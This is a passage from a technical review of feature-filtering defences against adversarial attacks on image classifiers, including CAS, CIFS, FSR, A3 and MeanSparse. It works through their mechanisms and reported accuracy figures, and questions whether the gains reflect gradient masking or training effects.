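where p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the two highest scores. During training, the true class replaces the top guess. A mask function turns the relevances into multipliers, and each channel of z is multiplied by its own. Yan and colleagues tried three functions:

- The sigmoid, mₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10gₖ)), works almost like a switch. Negative relevance gives a multiplier near 0, and positive relevance one near 1.
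- The softplus, mₖ = log(1 + exp(5gₖ)) / 5, also removes channels with negative relevance, but lets the multiplier grow with positive relevance.
- The softmax, mₖ = exp(gₖ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ), makes the channels compete for a fixed total.

The three versions scored 49.87%, 50.38% and 51.23% under PGD-20, compared with 46.64% without CIFS. The main tests use the softmax version, with one module in each of the last two blocks.

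The rest of the network could in principle supply the relevances instead of the probe, but training would then need second derivatives, and even higher ones with several modules, which makes it unstable. The probes take less computation, adding only six seconds to a training epoch of 166 seconds.

### A four-channel example

Suppose the last feature map has four channels and the probe is linear, so each class score is a weighted sum of the channel averages. The weights and averages below are invented, and the image shows a cat:

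| Channel | Weight for cat | Weight for dog | Weight for ship | Clean image | Mild attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Whiskers | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Floppy ears | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Water | −3 | −1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

On the clean image, the probe's scores are 3.0 for cat, 1.7 for dog and −2.8 for ship. Raising every activation in a channel by δ raises the channel's average by δ, so a channel's relevance is the sum of its weights for the top two classes. For cat and dog, the relevances are 4, 1, 1 and −4. The sigmoid turns these into multipliers of about 1, 1, 1 and 0, which switches off the water channel.

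After the mild attack, the scores are 1.0 for cat and 1.7 for dog, so the guess is wrong. But cat and dog are still the top two, and the mask is the same as before. If the network's last layer has the same weights as the probe, removing the water channel changes the scores to 2.5 for cat and 2.2 for dog, so CIFS corrects the error.

CAS would have made the error worse. It multiplies the channels by the weights for dog, the guessed class, which gives 1.8, −0.6, 1.0 and −0.5. With the same last layer, the scores are 2.9 for cat and 6.7 for dog, so dog's lead grows from 0.7 to 3.8. CAS always raises the guessed class's score in this way, because each channel now contributes to that score its average times the square of the weight, which is never negative.

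The strong attack also defeats CIFS. The probe's scores are −1.5 for cat, 0.9 for dog and 0.7 for ship, so cat is no longer in the top two. The relevances for dog and ship are 0, −2, 1 and 2, and the multipliers are 0.5, 0, 1 and 1. CIFS switches off the whiskers channel and keeps the water channel. The mask increases cat's gap behind the leading class from 2.4 points to 4.4.

### Attacking the guess

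With ten classes, CAS has only ten possible sets of multipliers, one for each guess, and CIFS with a linear probe has 45, one for each pair of classes. A small change to the image usually doesn't change the guess, so the multipliers stay the same and the gradient of the final loss doesn't show how to change them. PGD on the final loss can therefore miss the easiest way to fool the network. The attacker can avoid this problem by raising the loss of the auxiliary classifier or probe, which has ordinary gradients.

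Yan and colleagues did this for both modules. They placed each in the last two blocks of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and varied how much the PGD-20 attack concentrated on each part:

| What the attack targets | Accuracy with CAS | Accuracy with CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 88.45% | 52.64% |
| Final answer and both guesses, weighted as in training | 49.76% | 51.23% |
| Both guesses | 47.06% | 51.45% |
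| Guess of the earlier module only | 45.29% | 54.96% |
| Guess of the later module only | 87.87% | 52.30% |

The CAS network's clean accuracy was 86.73%, so the attack on the final answer raised its accuracy. One-step FGSM with the same target lowered it to 83.17%, and the greater success of a one-step attack is another of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. The weighted attack is close to the one Bai and colleagues used and gives a similar result. Attacking only the earlier guess turned a three-point gain over the baseline into a one-point loss.

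CAS's training procedure probably explains why the earlier guess matters so much. During training, the layers after the module always receive features multiplied by the true class's weights, so they can reduce their loss by learning to recognise those weights. When classifying new images, they would then repeat whatever class the module guessed. A version of CIFS that used only the top class behaved this way. When Yan and colleagues attacked its guess, the guess and the final answer were each right for 47.24% of images, and attacking everything at once did not lower accuracy further.

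With two classes, the final answer depends only partly on the guess. Under an attack on the earlier probe, the probe's guess was right for 48.72% of images and the final answer was right for 54.96%. The final answer must therefore have been right despite a wrong guess on at least 6% of the images, as in the mild attack in the example. Three classes worked slightly worse than two.

CIFS relies on the true class staying in the top two. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without the module, the true class stayed there for 71.71% of images under PGD-20. But PGD-20 is designed only to cause a misclassification, which doesn't require pushing the true class into third place. An attacker who knows about CIFS could raise the scores of two wrong classes together, as in the strong attack above. Yan and colleagues report no attack with this goal, so the 51.23% may be too high.

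Bai and colleagues had also attacked the CAS module on its own and concluded that it was robust. Under PGD-20 it scored 47.99%, while a network without CAS scored 46.50%. They used a single module in the last block, which may be why their result differs from the later one. They also report AutoAttack gains of 0.9 to 2.8 points at the end of training and 0.1 to 1.4 points at the best epoch. However, Gonçalves and colleagues found that adding either CAS or CIFS lowered AutoAttack accuracy in every combination of network, data set and training method they tried.

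A later paper, *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022), argues that scaling a whole channel uniformly can lose information, and computes a separate multiplier for each activation. The multipliers still depend on an auxiliary classifier's guess of the class, so an attacker has the same kind of target.

### CIFS and early stopping

Most of the gain from CIFS comes from avoiding a problem that early stopping also avoids. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then falls while the network continues to improve on its training images. Yan and colleagues' baseline peaked at 50.64% under PGD-20 around epoch 75 and had dropped to 46.62% by epoch 120. The CIFS network stayed close to its peak. The main results compare the networks at the end of training, which favours CIFS. The paper's appendix also gives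 the best epochs, and the comparison looks quite different there:

| Network and data | PGD-100, last epoch, without → with CIFS | PGD-100, best epoch, without → with CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 44.72% → 48.70% | 49.47% → 49.76% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 47.08% → 51.51% | 54.17% → 52.03% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 45.81% → 47.49% | 47.59% → 48.36% |

On CIFAR-10, a gain of about four points shrinks to 0.3 points for ResNet-18 and becomes a two-point loss for the wide network. Yan and colleagues suggest that suppressing channels reduces the network's capacity, which would explain both the weaker overfitting and the lower peak.

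CIFS also lowered clean accuracy at the last epoch, from 84.56% to 83.86% for ResNet-18 and, according to Yan and colleagues' conference slides, from 87.29% to 85.56% for the wide network. At the best epoch, ResNet-18 lost 1.2 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.3 points of robustness. Combining CIFS with TRADES raised clean accuracy from 83.96% to 85.20% but lowered accuracy under PGD-100 from 48.83% to 43.65%.

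### Weighting positions instead of channels

An earlier attention module, from Liu and JaJa's *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2018), avoids the explicit guess. They claimed gains in both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training. The module weights positions in the feature map, so it can reduce the influence of an image's background but can't switch off a channel.

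The network first summarises the whole image in a vector g. For each position n of the last feature map, a small network f compares g with the activations lₙ at that position and returns a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the classifier receives the weighted average h:

wₙ = exp(f(lₙ, g)) / Σⱼ exp(f(lⱼ, g)),  h = Σₙ wₙ lₙ

Liu and JaJa combined this with a training loss that penalises the distance between the final features of a clean image and those of its attacked copy. They tested the module and the loss separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a narrow residual network and one three times as wide:

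| Training | Narrow, clean | Narrow, PGD-200 | Wide, clean | Wide, PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.79% | 38.64% | 85.41% | 37.20% |
| With attention module | 82.43% | 40.72% | 86.48% | 38.89% |
| With feature loss | 79.52% | 43.70% | 84.65% | 40.24% |
| With both | 81.20% | 44.54% | 85.98% | 40.67% |

The module raised clean accuracy by one to two points and robust accuracy by about two. The loss provided most of the combined method's robustness, but lowered clean accuracy when used alone. On CIFAR-100, the module alone raised clean accuracy from 52.70% to 53.67%, but adding the loss lowered it to 50.66%, so the claim that both measures improve holds on that dataset only for the module alone.

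The module's gain in robustness also depends on the attack. Under 100 steps of the C&W attack, which lowers the true class's score relative to the highest wrong one, the module raised the narrow network's accuracy by only 0.3 points. The module also replaces the network's average pooling with a convolutional layer and two pooling steps, and Liu and JaJa did not test these extra layers without the attention weights.

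An attacker can still influence the weights, because g comes from the attacked image. But the weights change smoothly with the image, so ordinary white-box PGD can account for them without a separate attack on a guess. Overfitting is a more serious doubt. The wide baseline was less robust than the narrow one, which Liu and JaJa attribute to overfitting that early stopping could fix. They didn't run the comparison with early stopping, which removed most of the gain for CIFS.

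## Is it better to repair suspect features than to discard them?

Repairing suspect features has done slightly better than discarding them in direct tests, but the repaired features account for little of the gain in robustness. With FSR, the best-known repair module, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 45.82% accuracy under AutoAttack when it used only the features that the module classified as robust, and 46.41% when it also used the repaired features. Much of the benefit comes from training with the module, and with A3 most of it remains after the module is switched off.

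### How FSR separates and repairs

CAS and CIFS suppress whole channels. In *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) argue that this wastes information, because Ilyas and colleagues had shown that a network can learn to classify images from non-robust features alone. That finding doesn't establish that repair is better, because repair can only help where the attack has left some information in the features.

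FSR works on single activations. A small convolutional network, the Separation Net, gives each activation in the feature map f a robustness score r. The module turns the scores into a mask m with values between 0 and 1, using a function called the Gumbel softmax. During training this function adds random noise to the scores. In use the noise is fixed and cancels out, which leaves

m = 1 / (1 + exp(−r/τ)),  with τ = 0.1

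A score of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.99, so the mask is nearly an on-off switch. Kim and colleagues avoided a true switch because it has no usable gradient and could cause gradient masking. Their steep curve only reduces this problem, because the mask barely changes when a score is far from zero. An adaptive attacker could compute gradients with a larger τ, which makes the curve less steep.

The mask splits the feature map into a robust part and a suspect part:

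f⁺ = m · f,  f⁻ = (1 − m) · f

A second network R, the Recalibration Net, takes the suspect part and computes a correction. The module adds this to the suspect part, then puts the two parts back together:

f̃⁻ = f⁻ + (1 − m) · R(f⁻),  f̃ = f⁺ + f̃⁻

Because f⁺ and f⁻ add up to f, the output is f + (1 − m) · R(f⁻). For example, an activation of 2.0 with a score of −0.1 has a mask value of 0.27, so 0.54 goes to the robust part and 1.46 to the suspect part. If R returns 0.5, the output is 2.0 + 0.73 × 0.5, or about 2.37. FSR therefore keeps the original features and adds a learned correction, much as Xie and colleagues' denoising block does. According to the paper, R ends in a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If so, the correction can raise an activation but never lower it.

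Two extra losses tell the networks what to look for. Both use a small auxiliary classifier, which predicts class probabilities p⁺, p⁻ and p̃⁻ from the robust, suspect and repaired parts:

L_sep = −log p⁺(true class) − log p⁻(likeliest wrong class)

L_rec = −log p̃⁻(true class)

The separation loss trains the mask to put evidence for the true class in one part and evidence for the highest-scoring wrong class in the other. The recalibration loss trains the corrections to make the suspect part indicate the true class. Training adds both losses, each with a weight of 1, to the ordinary adversarial loss. The final prediction doesn't use the auxiliary classifier, so FSR has no provisional guess like the one that made CAS easy to attack.

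### What the suspect features still contain

To test whether the suspect part is worth keeping, Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with FSR on CIFAR-10 and then passed only some of its features to the later layers. They also trained versions without one of the two stages. All the attacks had a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Features used for the prediction | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
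| Adversarial training, no module | All | 44.11% |
| Separation only | Robust part | 44.96% |
| Repair only, no mask | Whole map, repaired | 45.47% |
| Full FSR | Robust part | 45.82% |
| Full FSR | Suspect part, unrepaired | 28.39% |
| Full FSR | Suspect part, repaired | 44.52% |
| Full FSR | Robust and repaired parts | 46.41% |

The suspect part clearly holds class information, since it gives 28.39% accuracy, against 10% for guessing, even though the separation loss pushes it towards wrong answers. Repair raises this to 44.52%, but some of that increase may come from the mask. The Separation Net computes the mask from the whole feature map, so the pattern of high and low mask values can also give the later layers information about the robust part.

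Using the repaired part alongside the robust part adds only 0.59 points, so most of what the repaired part contains is already in the robust part. Repair is more useful during training. A network trained with separation alone scored 44.96%, while one trained with both stages scored 45.82% even when its repaired features were left out. So about 0.9 of the 1.45 points that repair adds remain without the repaired features. This may understate the training effect, since the later layers had been trained on both parts.

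The version with no mask, an extra three-layer network with its own loss, is the closest thing to a control for added capacity. It gives 1.36 points of FSR's 2.3-point gain, so choosing which features to repair accounts for less than one point.

Kim and colleagues also measured how close the features of attacked images lie to those of clean ones. They classified each attacked image by a vote of its five nearest neighbours among the clean images. The vote was right for 66.21% of images with the robust part alone and for 70.91% with both parts. Repair therefore seems to bring features closer to their clean values, but it improves the final classification much less.

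### FSR's clean accuracy

FSR lowered the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 by 3.6 points, from 85.02% to 81.46%, and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points. With TRADES, clean accuracy fell from 86.31% to 84.49% and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 46.81% to 48.45%. With MART, clean accuracy rose from 82.73% to 83.28% and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 44.27% to 46.55%.

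Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the module's purpose. It is designed to repair activations that an attack has distorted, and a clean image has none, so it alters features that were fine. This explanation is plausible, but it would apply equally to MART and to the house numbers in SVHN, where clean accuracy rose with two of the three training methods.

Two other groups found smaller effects when they re-ran FSR. Gonçalves and colleagues, using the same network and ordinary adversarial training, measured a 2.3-point loss in clean accuracy and a 1.6-point gain in accuracy under AutoAttack. The other re-run, published with the graph-based module described below, used the larger WRN-34-10 and showed a loss of 1.2 points and a gain of 0.7.

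The gains look much larger under other attacks. The paper's headline gain of 8.57 points comes from a different network, VGG16, trained with TRADES on SVHN and tested with PGD-20. In the same setting, the gain was 4.8 points when an image counted only if the network classified it correctly under all of FGSM, two lengths of PGD and C&W. On CIFAR-10, FSR raised accuracy under the black-box attack NAttack from 39.55% to 52.65%, but AutoAttack reduced the FSR network's accuracy to 46.41%, so NAttack must have missed some adversarial examples, as it did on CAS.

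### RSA and its feature refinement module

The first of the RSA algorithm's (2023) three components is called a feature refinement module. It replaces the lowest activation in each channel with that channel's average and has no learned parameters. The designers had observed that attacks weaken the channels that respond most strongly to clean images, and they wanted to strengthen these channels again without disturbing the rest of the feature map.

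It's hard to see how such a small change could undo an attack. In a 4 by 4 grid of activations whose lowest value is zero, the replacement raises the channel's average by a sixteenth. If every channel contains a zero, which is common after a ReLU, all the averages rise by the same proportion, so their relative sizes don't change.

The second component extends CAS by rescaling positions as well as channels. It rescales both according to the class that auxiliary classifiers predict, so an attacker can target those predictions, as Yan and colleagues did with CAS. The third component adds two training losses. One pulls the features of each class together, and the other makes a map of the network's activations resemble that of a teacher network trained only on clean images.

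On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RSA's designers report that it scored more than two points higher than CAS and CIFS on clean images, more than ten points higher under PGD-20 and more than five points higher under AutoAttack. They also tested the components separately. The refinement module improved robustness somewhat but reduced clean accuracy the most of the three. The alignment losses gave the highest clean accuracy but little robustness. RSA's good clean accuracy therefore seems to come more from the teacher network than from feature refinement.

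### Repair by averaging similar channels

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Harmonizing Feature Maps*, repair each channel with the help of others. Their module, FMR-GC, treats the channels as points in a graph and connects each one to the five most similar. The similarity of channels i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = exp( −(x̄ᵢ − x̄ⱼ)² / σ² )

where x̄ᵢ is the average activation in channel i and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The module then averages each channel with its neighbours, multiplies the result by a learned weight matrix and adds the original features back. Similarity depends only on the averages, so a channel that detects fur and one that detects water can become neighbours if they happen to be equally active.

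With one module after the first layer of WRN-34-10, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Clean, without → with FMR-GC | AutoAttack, without → with FMR-GC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.17% → 86.80% | 51.69% → 54.64% |
| TRADES | 85.72% → 85.58% | 53.40% → 54.25% |
| AWP | 85.57% → 85.62% | 53.90% → 56.37% |

AWP is a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights. A gain of three points with no loss of clean accuracy would be among the best results for any module. Averaging without the learned weights produced 2.3 of the 2.7 points that ResNet-18 gained under AutoAttack, so FMR-GC works mainly by smoothing across channels.

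Other results in the paper cast doubt on these figures. Zhang, Weng and colleagues also trained a wide network without adversarial training. An ordinary network usually has close to 0% accuracy at this budget, but theirs had 13.73% under AutoAttack with no module. With one module it had 24.77% under AutoAttack and 23.76% under 50-step PGD, and with three modules it had 30.19% and 27.95%. Something was wrong with the attack or its settings, because AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD and should leave fewer images correctly classified than plain PGD does.

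The module may also mask gradients. The choice of the five nearest channels changes abruptly when two averages change places, and the gradient can't be used to locate these changes. With adversarial training, AutoAttack gives the lowest scores, as it should, but the gain still needs an independent test that accounts for the changing graph.

### Uncertainty and alignment

EMFF (2025) judges how uncertain features are using evidential deep learning, in which a network predicts the amount of evidence for each class as well as the most likely class. FTA2C (2026) separates and repairs features as FSR does, and also tries to bring the repaired features of an attacked image closer to those of the clean original.

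Gonçalves and colleagues re-ran EMFF and FTA2C on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, EMFF lowered clean accuracy from 85.04% to 81.82% and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.28% to 45.84%. FTA2C reached 82.35% clean accuracy and 45.42% AutoAttack accuracy, no improvement over FSR's 82.78% and 45.92%. With TRADES training, however, FTA2C raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.98% to 48.68% with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and did better than FSR on both measures. Gonçalves and colleagues designed a competing module, but they used the official code and recommended settings for these tests.

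A defence can also combine repair and discarding. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers classifiers that combine several views of the same object. Its method splits each view into clean and adversarial parts, repairs what it can and then uses an attention step to ignore what it cannot repair.

### How A3 rescales features

Gonçalves and colleagues took the idea for A3 from methods for spotting images unlike anything in the training data, which multiply all the activations by

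exp( sum of all activations / sum of the largest activations )

If the largest activations make up half the total, the factor is e², or about 7.4. Such large factors would make adversarial training unstable. Choosing the largest activations is also the kind of hard selection that masked the gradients in k-winners-take-all. A3 replaces the selection with a learned mask and the exponential with a logarithm.

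The module first averages each channel and multiplies the list of averages by a learned matrix. The same Gumbel softmax as in FSR turns the result into a mask m, with one value near 0 or 1 for each channel. Let a₍c₎ be the sum of the absolute activations in channel c. A3 then computes

s₁ = Σ a₍c₎,  s₂ = Σ a₍c₎ · m₍c₎

f_m = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

Scale = f_m · m + (1 − f_m) · (1 − m)

Here s₁ is the total activation and s₂ the part in the masked channels. The module produces two versions of the feature map z:

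attenuated: z · (1 − Scale)

amplified: z · (1 + Scale)

Suppose there are four channels, with invented activation sums of 500, 400, 70 and 29, and the mask picks out the last two. Then s₁ is 999 and s₂ is 99, so f_m = ln 100 / ln 1000 = 2/3. The masked channels have a Scale of 2/3 and the others a Scale of 1/3:

| Channel | Mask | Original sum | Attenuated | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 0 | 500 | 333 | 667 |
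| Tail | 0 | 400 | 267 | 533 |
| Sky | 1 | 70 | 23 | 117 |
| Water | 1 | 29 | 10 | 48 |

Attenuation weakens every channel, but it weakens the sky and water channels more than the rest, cutting their share of the total from 9.9% to 5.2%. Amplification raises their share to 12.1%.

The logarithm gives a small group of channels a large factor. A3 dampens the masked group more than the rest whenever f_m exceeds 1/2, which happens when 1 + s₂ is larger than √(1 + s₁). In the example, the masked group needs only 3% of the total activation to reach this threshold. If A3 used the simple ratio s₂/s₁ instead of the logarithms, f_m would be 0.1, and A3 would keep 90% of the sky and water channels and only 10% of the wing and tail.

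### The ranking and contrastive losses

Only the attenuated version decides the class when the classifier is in use. The amplified version serves in training as an example of what to avoid. The ranking loss compares the ordinary classification loss, CE, of the attenuated attacked image with that of the amplified clean image:

L_rank = max( CE(attenuated, attacked) − CE(amplified, clean), 0 )

The loss is zero when the attenuated channels already give a better prediction than the amplified ones. Otherwise, the network can reduce the loss by improving the prediction from the attenuated channels or worsening the one from the amplified channels. This pushes the mask towards selecting channels that mislead the classifier when amplified.

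The contrastive loss works on the class scores. Let u be the cosine similarity between the attenuated scores for the attacked and clean versions of an image, and v the similarity between the attenuated scores for the attacked version and the amplified scores for the clean one. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. The loss is

L_cl = −log [ exp(u/10) / ( exp(u/10) + exp(v/10) ) ]

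Because u and v lie between −1 and 1, this loss is very nearly ln 2 − (u − v)/20. The network reduces it by making the attenuated scores agree for clean and attacked images, and by making the amplified scores point in a different direction from the attenuated ones. If A3 scaled every channel equally, the two sets of scores would have almost the same direction, so the loss also favours a mask that divides the channels. In training, the contrastive loss has a weight of 5 and the ranking loss has a weight of 1.

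### Training effect and filter effect

Gonçalves and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with A3 on CIFAR-10, then changed what the module did in use. This separates the filter from everything the network had learned while training with it:

| Training | Module in use | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without A3 | None | 85.04% | 49.12% | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
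| With A3 | Off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 48.87% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| With A3 | Attenuating | 84.37% | 58.66% | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |
| With A3 | Amplifying | 84.16% | 50.38% | 47.81% | 50.69% | 45.92% |

A3 raises AutoAttack accuracy by 3.0 points, and 2.44 of those points remain with the filter off. The filter itself adds 0.56 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.74 points. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error on each AutoAttack figure is about half a point, so it isn't certain whether the filter raises or lowers AutoAttack accuracy. Without the filter, the network matches the baseline's clean accuracy and is clearly more robust, so switching A3 off after training is a reasonable choice. Even the amplifying version, which was trained to do worse, beats the baseline by 1.6 points under AutoAttack.

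The filter looks far more useful under PGD, where it adds 7.1 points with 20 steps and 8.1 with 100, than under C&W, where it adds only 0.7. PGD follows the ordinary classification loss, while C&W and part of AutoAttack compare class scores directly. The filter apparently makes the ordinary loss a poor guide for finding adversarial examples, most of which still exist. This is a mild form of gradient masking, and training may encourage it because the training attack was also PGD.

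Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that A3 doesn't mask gradients, because accuracy falls as attacks use more steps and larger budgets, and because the black-box part of AutoAttack is weaker than the white-box parts. Popovic and colleagues had warned that a defence can pass such checks and still mask gradients. A3's accuracy is almost ten points higher under PGD-100 than under AutoAttack, compared with a three-point gap for the baseline.

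The same pattern runs through the tests of A3's design:

| Version of A3 | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| Simple ratio instead of logarithms | 84.12% | 51.95% | 46.85% |
| Mask of exactly 0 or 1 | 83.93% | 52.23% | 46.83% |
| Ranking loss without the cut-off at zero | 84.29% | 52.05% | 46.84% |
| Module after the first block | 85.27% | 52.12% | 47.02% |
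| Without the contrastive loss | 83.57% | 58.02% | 46.70% |
| Without the ranking loss | 83.49% | 51.41% | 45.41% |

The logarithm, the soft mask, the cut-off and the position after the last block each seem to add more than six points of accuracy under PGD-20, but each adds less than half a point under AutoAttack. The best place for the module may be earlier in the network, judging by AutoAttack and clean accuracy. Placing it after the first block of ResNet-18 instead lowered robustness by 0.3 points and raised clean accuracy by 0.9. In WRN-34-10, moving it from the third block to the second raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 87.34% and left AutoAttack accuracy practically unchanged. Some other positions greatly reduced clean accuracy, which was only 71.13% with modules after both the third and fourth blocks of ResNet-18.

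The ranking loss is the only ingredient that matters much under AutoAttack, where removing it lowers accuracy by 1.9 points. The experiments remove only one loss at a time, so they don't show how A3 would perform with neither. They do suggest that the losses change the network itself. In a network trained with A3, attacked images produce a group of weak activations that clean images lack, even before the module rescales anything.

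*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint* (2024) describes another method with components for modifying and selecting features. According to the paper, the method adds no computation when the classifier is in use, which would mean its benefit comes entirely from training.

### What happens when A3 discards channels

Gonçalves and colleagues also tested discarding on the same trained network by setting the masked channels to zero instead of weakening them. Clean accuracy was 85.04% and AutoAttack accuracy 46.55%, compared with 84.37% and 47.28% when the channels were weakened. They take these results as support for FSR's claim that discarding non-robust features is a poor choice.

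Compared with repairing features, discarding them raised accuracy on clean images by about as much as it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, so the result doesn't clearly show that repair is better. The network had also never trained with those channels missing, so one trained that way might do better.

Comparing discarding with using no filter is more informative. In this network, removing the masked channels made little difference, changing clean accuracy by 0.07 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.17. If AutoAttack had depended on these channels, removing them should have made the network noticeably more robust, and if they had held important evidence, clean accuracy should have fallen. The network still classified 32.40% of clean images correctly using only the masked channels, so they do carry class information, but the other channels evidently carry it too.

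### Added parameters and computation

Gonçalves and colleagues give the cost of A3, FSR and FTA2C on ResNet-18, and Zhang, Weng and colleagues give that of FMR-GC. They count operations differently, so the last column shows the increase over each paper's own figure for the plain network:

| Module | Added parameters | Increase in parameters | Increase in computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | 0.27 million | 2.4% | 0.4% |
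| FSR | 1.26 million | 11% | 3.6% |
| FMR-GC | 2.09 million | 19% | 12% |
| FTA2C | 10.71 million | 96% | 31% |

Nearly all of A3's parameters are in the 512-by-512 matrix that produces the mask. The table covers only inference. Repeated attacks take up most of the training time, and Kim and colleagues found that FSR lengthened an epoch on ResNet-18 from 114 to 120 seconds.

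## Can a filter be added to a model that is already trained?

A filter can be added to a trained classifier with almost no loss of clean accuracy. One such filter, MeanSparse, raised the best AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. But MeanSparse also blocks gradients, and the attacks its designers ran don't show how much of the gain is real.

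### How MeanSparse works

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from a network that has already been through adversarial training. They argue that this training weakens non-robust features without removing them, and that the remains are small variations around each channel's average. The filter erases those variations. It sits before every activation function, which is the nonlinear step (such as a ReLU) that follows a layer's weighted sums. For a value a in a channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images, it returns

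a′ = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, otherwise a′ = a

A single number α sets the threshold for every channel in the network. Suppose a channel has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, and α is 0.25. The threshold is then 0.5, so the filter replaces everything between 0.5 and 1.5 with 1.0. The table follows five invented values before and after an attack that moves each of them by 0.2:

| Clean value | After the filter | Attacked value | After the filter | Change that gets through |
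|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.8 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

The filter removes two of the changes, passes two on, and triples the one that crosses the edge of the flat band. An attacker who knows where the edges are could make changes that cross them. If a channel's values followed a normal distribution, about a fifth of them would fall in the flat band at this threshold.

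Amini and colleagues use information theory to justify centring the band on the mean. They argue that common values carry little information and that values are most common near the mean. However, their comparison suggests that the centre matters little. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a band around zero with α = 0.20 gave 84.06% accuracy on clean images and 50.98% under APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD. A band around the channel mean gave 84.18% and 50.80% with α = 0.25, and 83.95% and 51.13% with α = 0.30.

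### Choosing the threshold

Gradient descent can't find α because the output usually doesn't change smoothly with the threshold. Amini and colleagues therefore measure the means and deviations in one pass over the training images, try a range of thresholds, and keep the one that gives the most robustness without a noticeable loss of clean accuracy. The pass took 102 seconds for one CIFAR-10 network and 89 minutes for ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet. Attack evaluations ran 2–3% slower with the filter in place.

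The right threshold varies between networks. These are the results for two ImageNet models under APGD with the cross-entropy loss:

| α | ConvNeXt-L, clean | ConvNeXt-L, attacked | RaWideResNet, clean | RaWideResNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 78.02% | 60.28% | 73.58% | 52.24% |
| 0.20 | 78.04% | 60.88% | 73.28% | 53.78% |
| 0.30 | 77.96% | 61.48% | 72.36% | 53.86% |
| 0.40 | 77.56% | 61.84% | 69.90% | 51.68% |
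| 0.50 | 76.90% | 62.32% | 61.78% | 43.06% |

With α = 0.50, ConvNeXt-L loses about one point of clean accuracy and RaWideResNet loses nearly twelve, so anyone who adds MeanSparse to a new model has to repeat the search for α.

The threshold search may have slightly inflated the results, because the published thresholds seem to be those that worked best on the test images. For the RaWideResNet on CIFAR-10, the published α of 0.25 gave the highest accuracy under attack on test images, 74.74%. The best α on training images was 0.20, which gave 74.52% on test images. This difference of about 0.2 points is too small to explain the gains.

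With the chosen thresholds, the filter raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the leading models at RobustBench's standard budgets:

| Data and network | Clean, without → with MeanSparse | AutoAttack, without → with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% → 93.63% | 73.71% → 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% → 95.49% | 84.97% → 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% → 75.17% | 42.67% → 44.78% |
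| ImageNet, Swin-L | 78.92% → 78.86% | 59.56% → 62.12% |

On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy is five images in 10,000. These networks evidently make little use of small variations around the mean when they classify clean images.

### How much of the gain comes from blocked gradients?

Inside the flat band the filter's gradient is zero. Training through it would stall, which is why Amini and colleagues add it only afterwards. An attacker's gradients disappear at the same places, and the paper acknowledges that this masking could explain the improvement under white-box attacks. To check, the researchers ran a black-box attack and an adaptive one on the ResNet-18, at a budget of 8/255:

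| Attack | No filter | α = 0.20 | α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.59% | 84.32% | 83.51% |
| APGD | 49.12% | 50.37% | 51.36% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 51.56% | 53.89% | 55.50% |
| The same PGD, adapted to the filter | 51.56% | 53.56% | 55.26% |
| Square Attack | 57.37% | 60.30% | 61.52% |

Square Attack is too weak to show that the gain in the last row reflects real robustness, though Amini and colleagues take it as evidence because the attack uses no gradients. Accuracy on the filtered networks is ten points higher under Square Attack than under APGD, so Square Attack can't reveal examples that APGD has missed. A flat band also hinders random search, since a small change that the filter absorbs doesn't affect the class scores.

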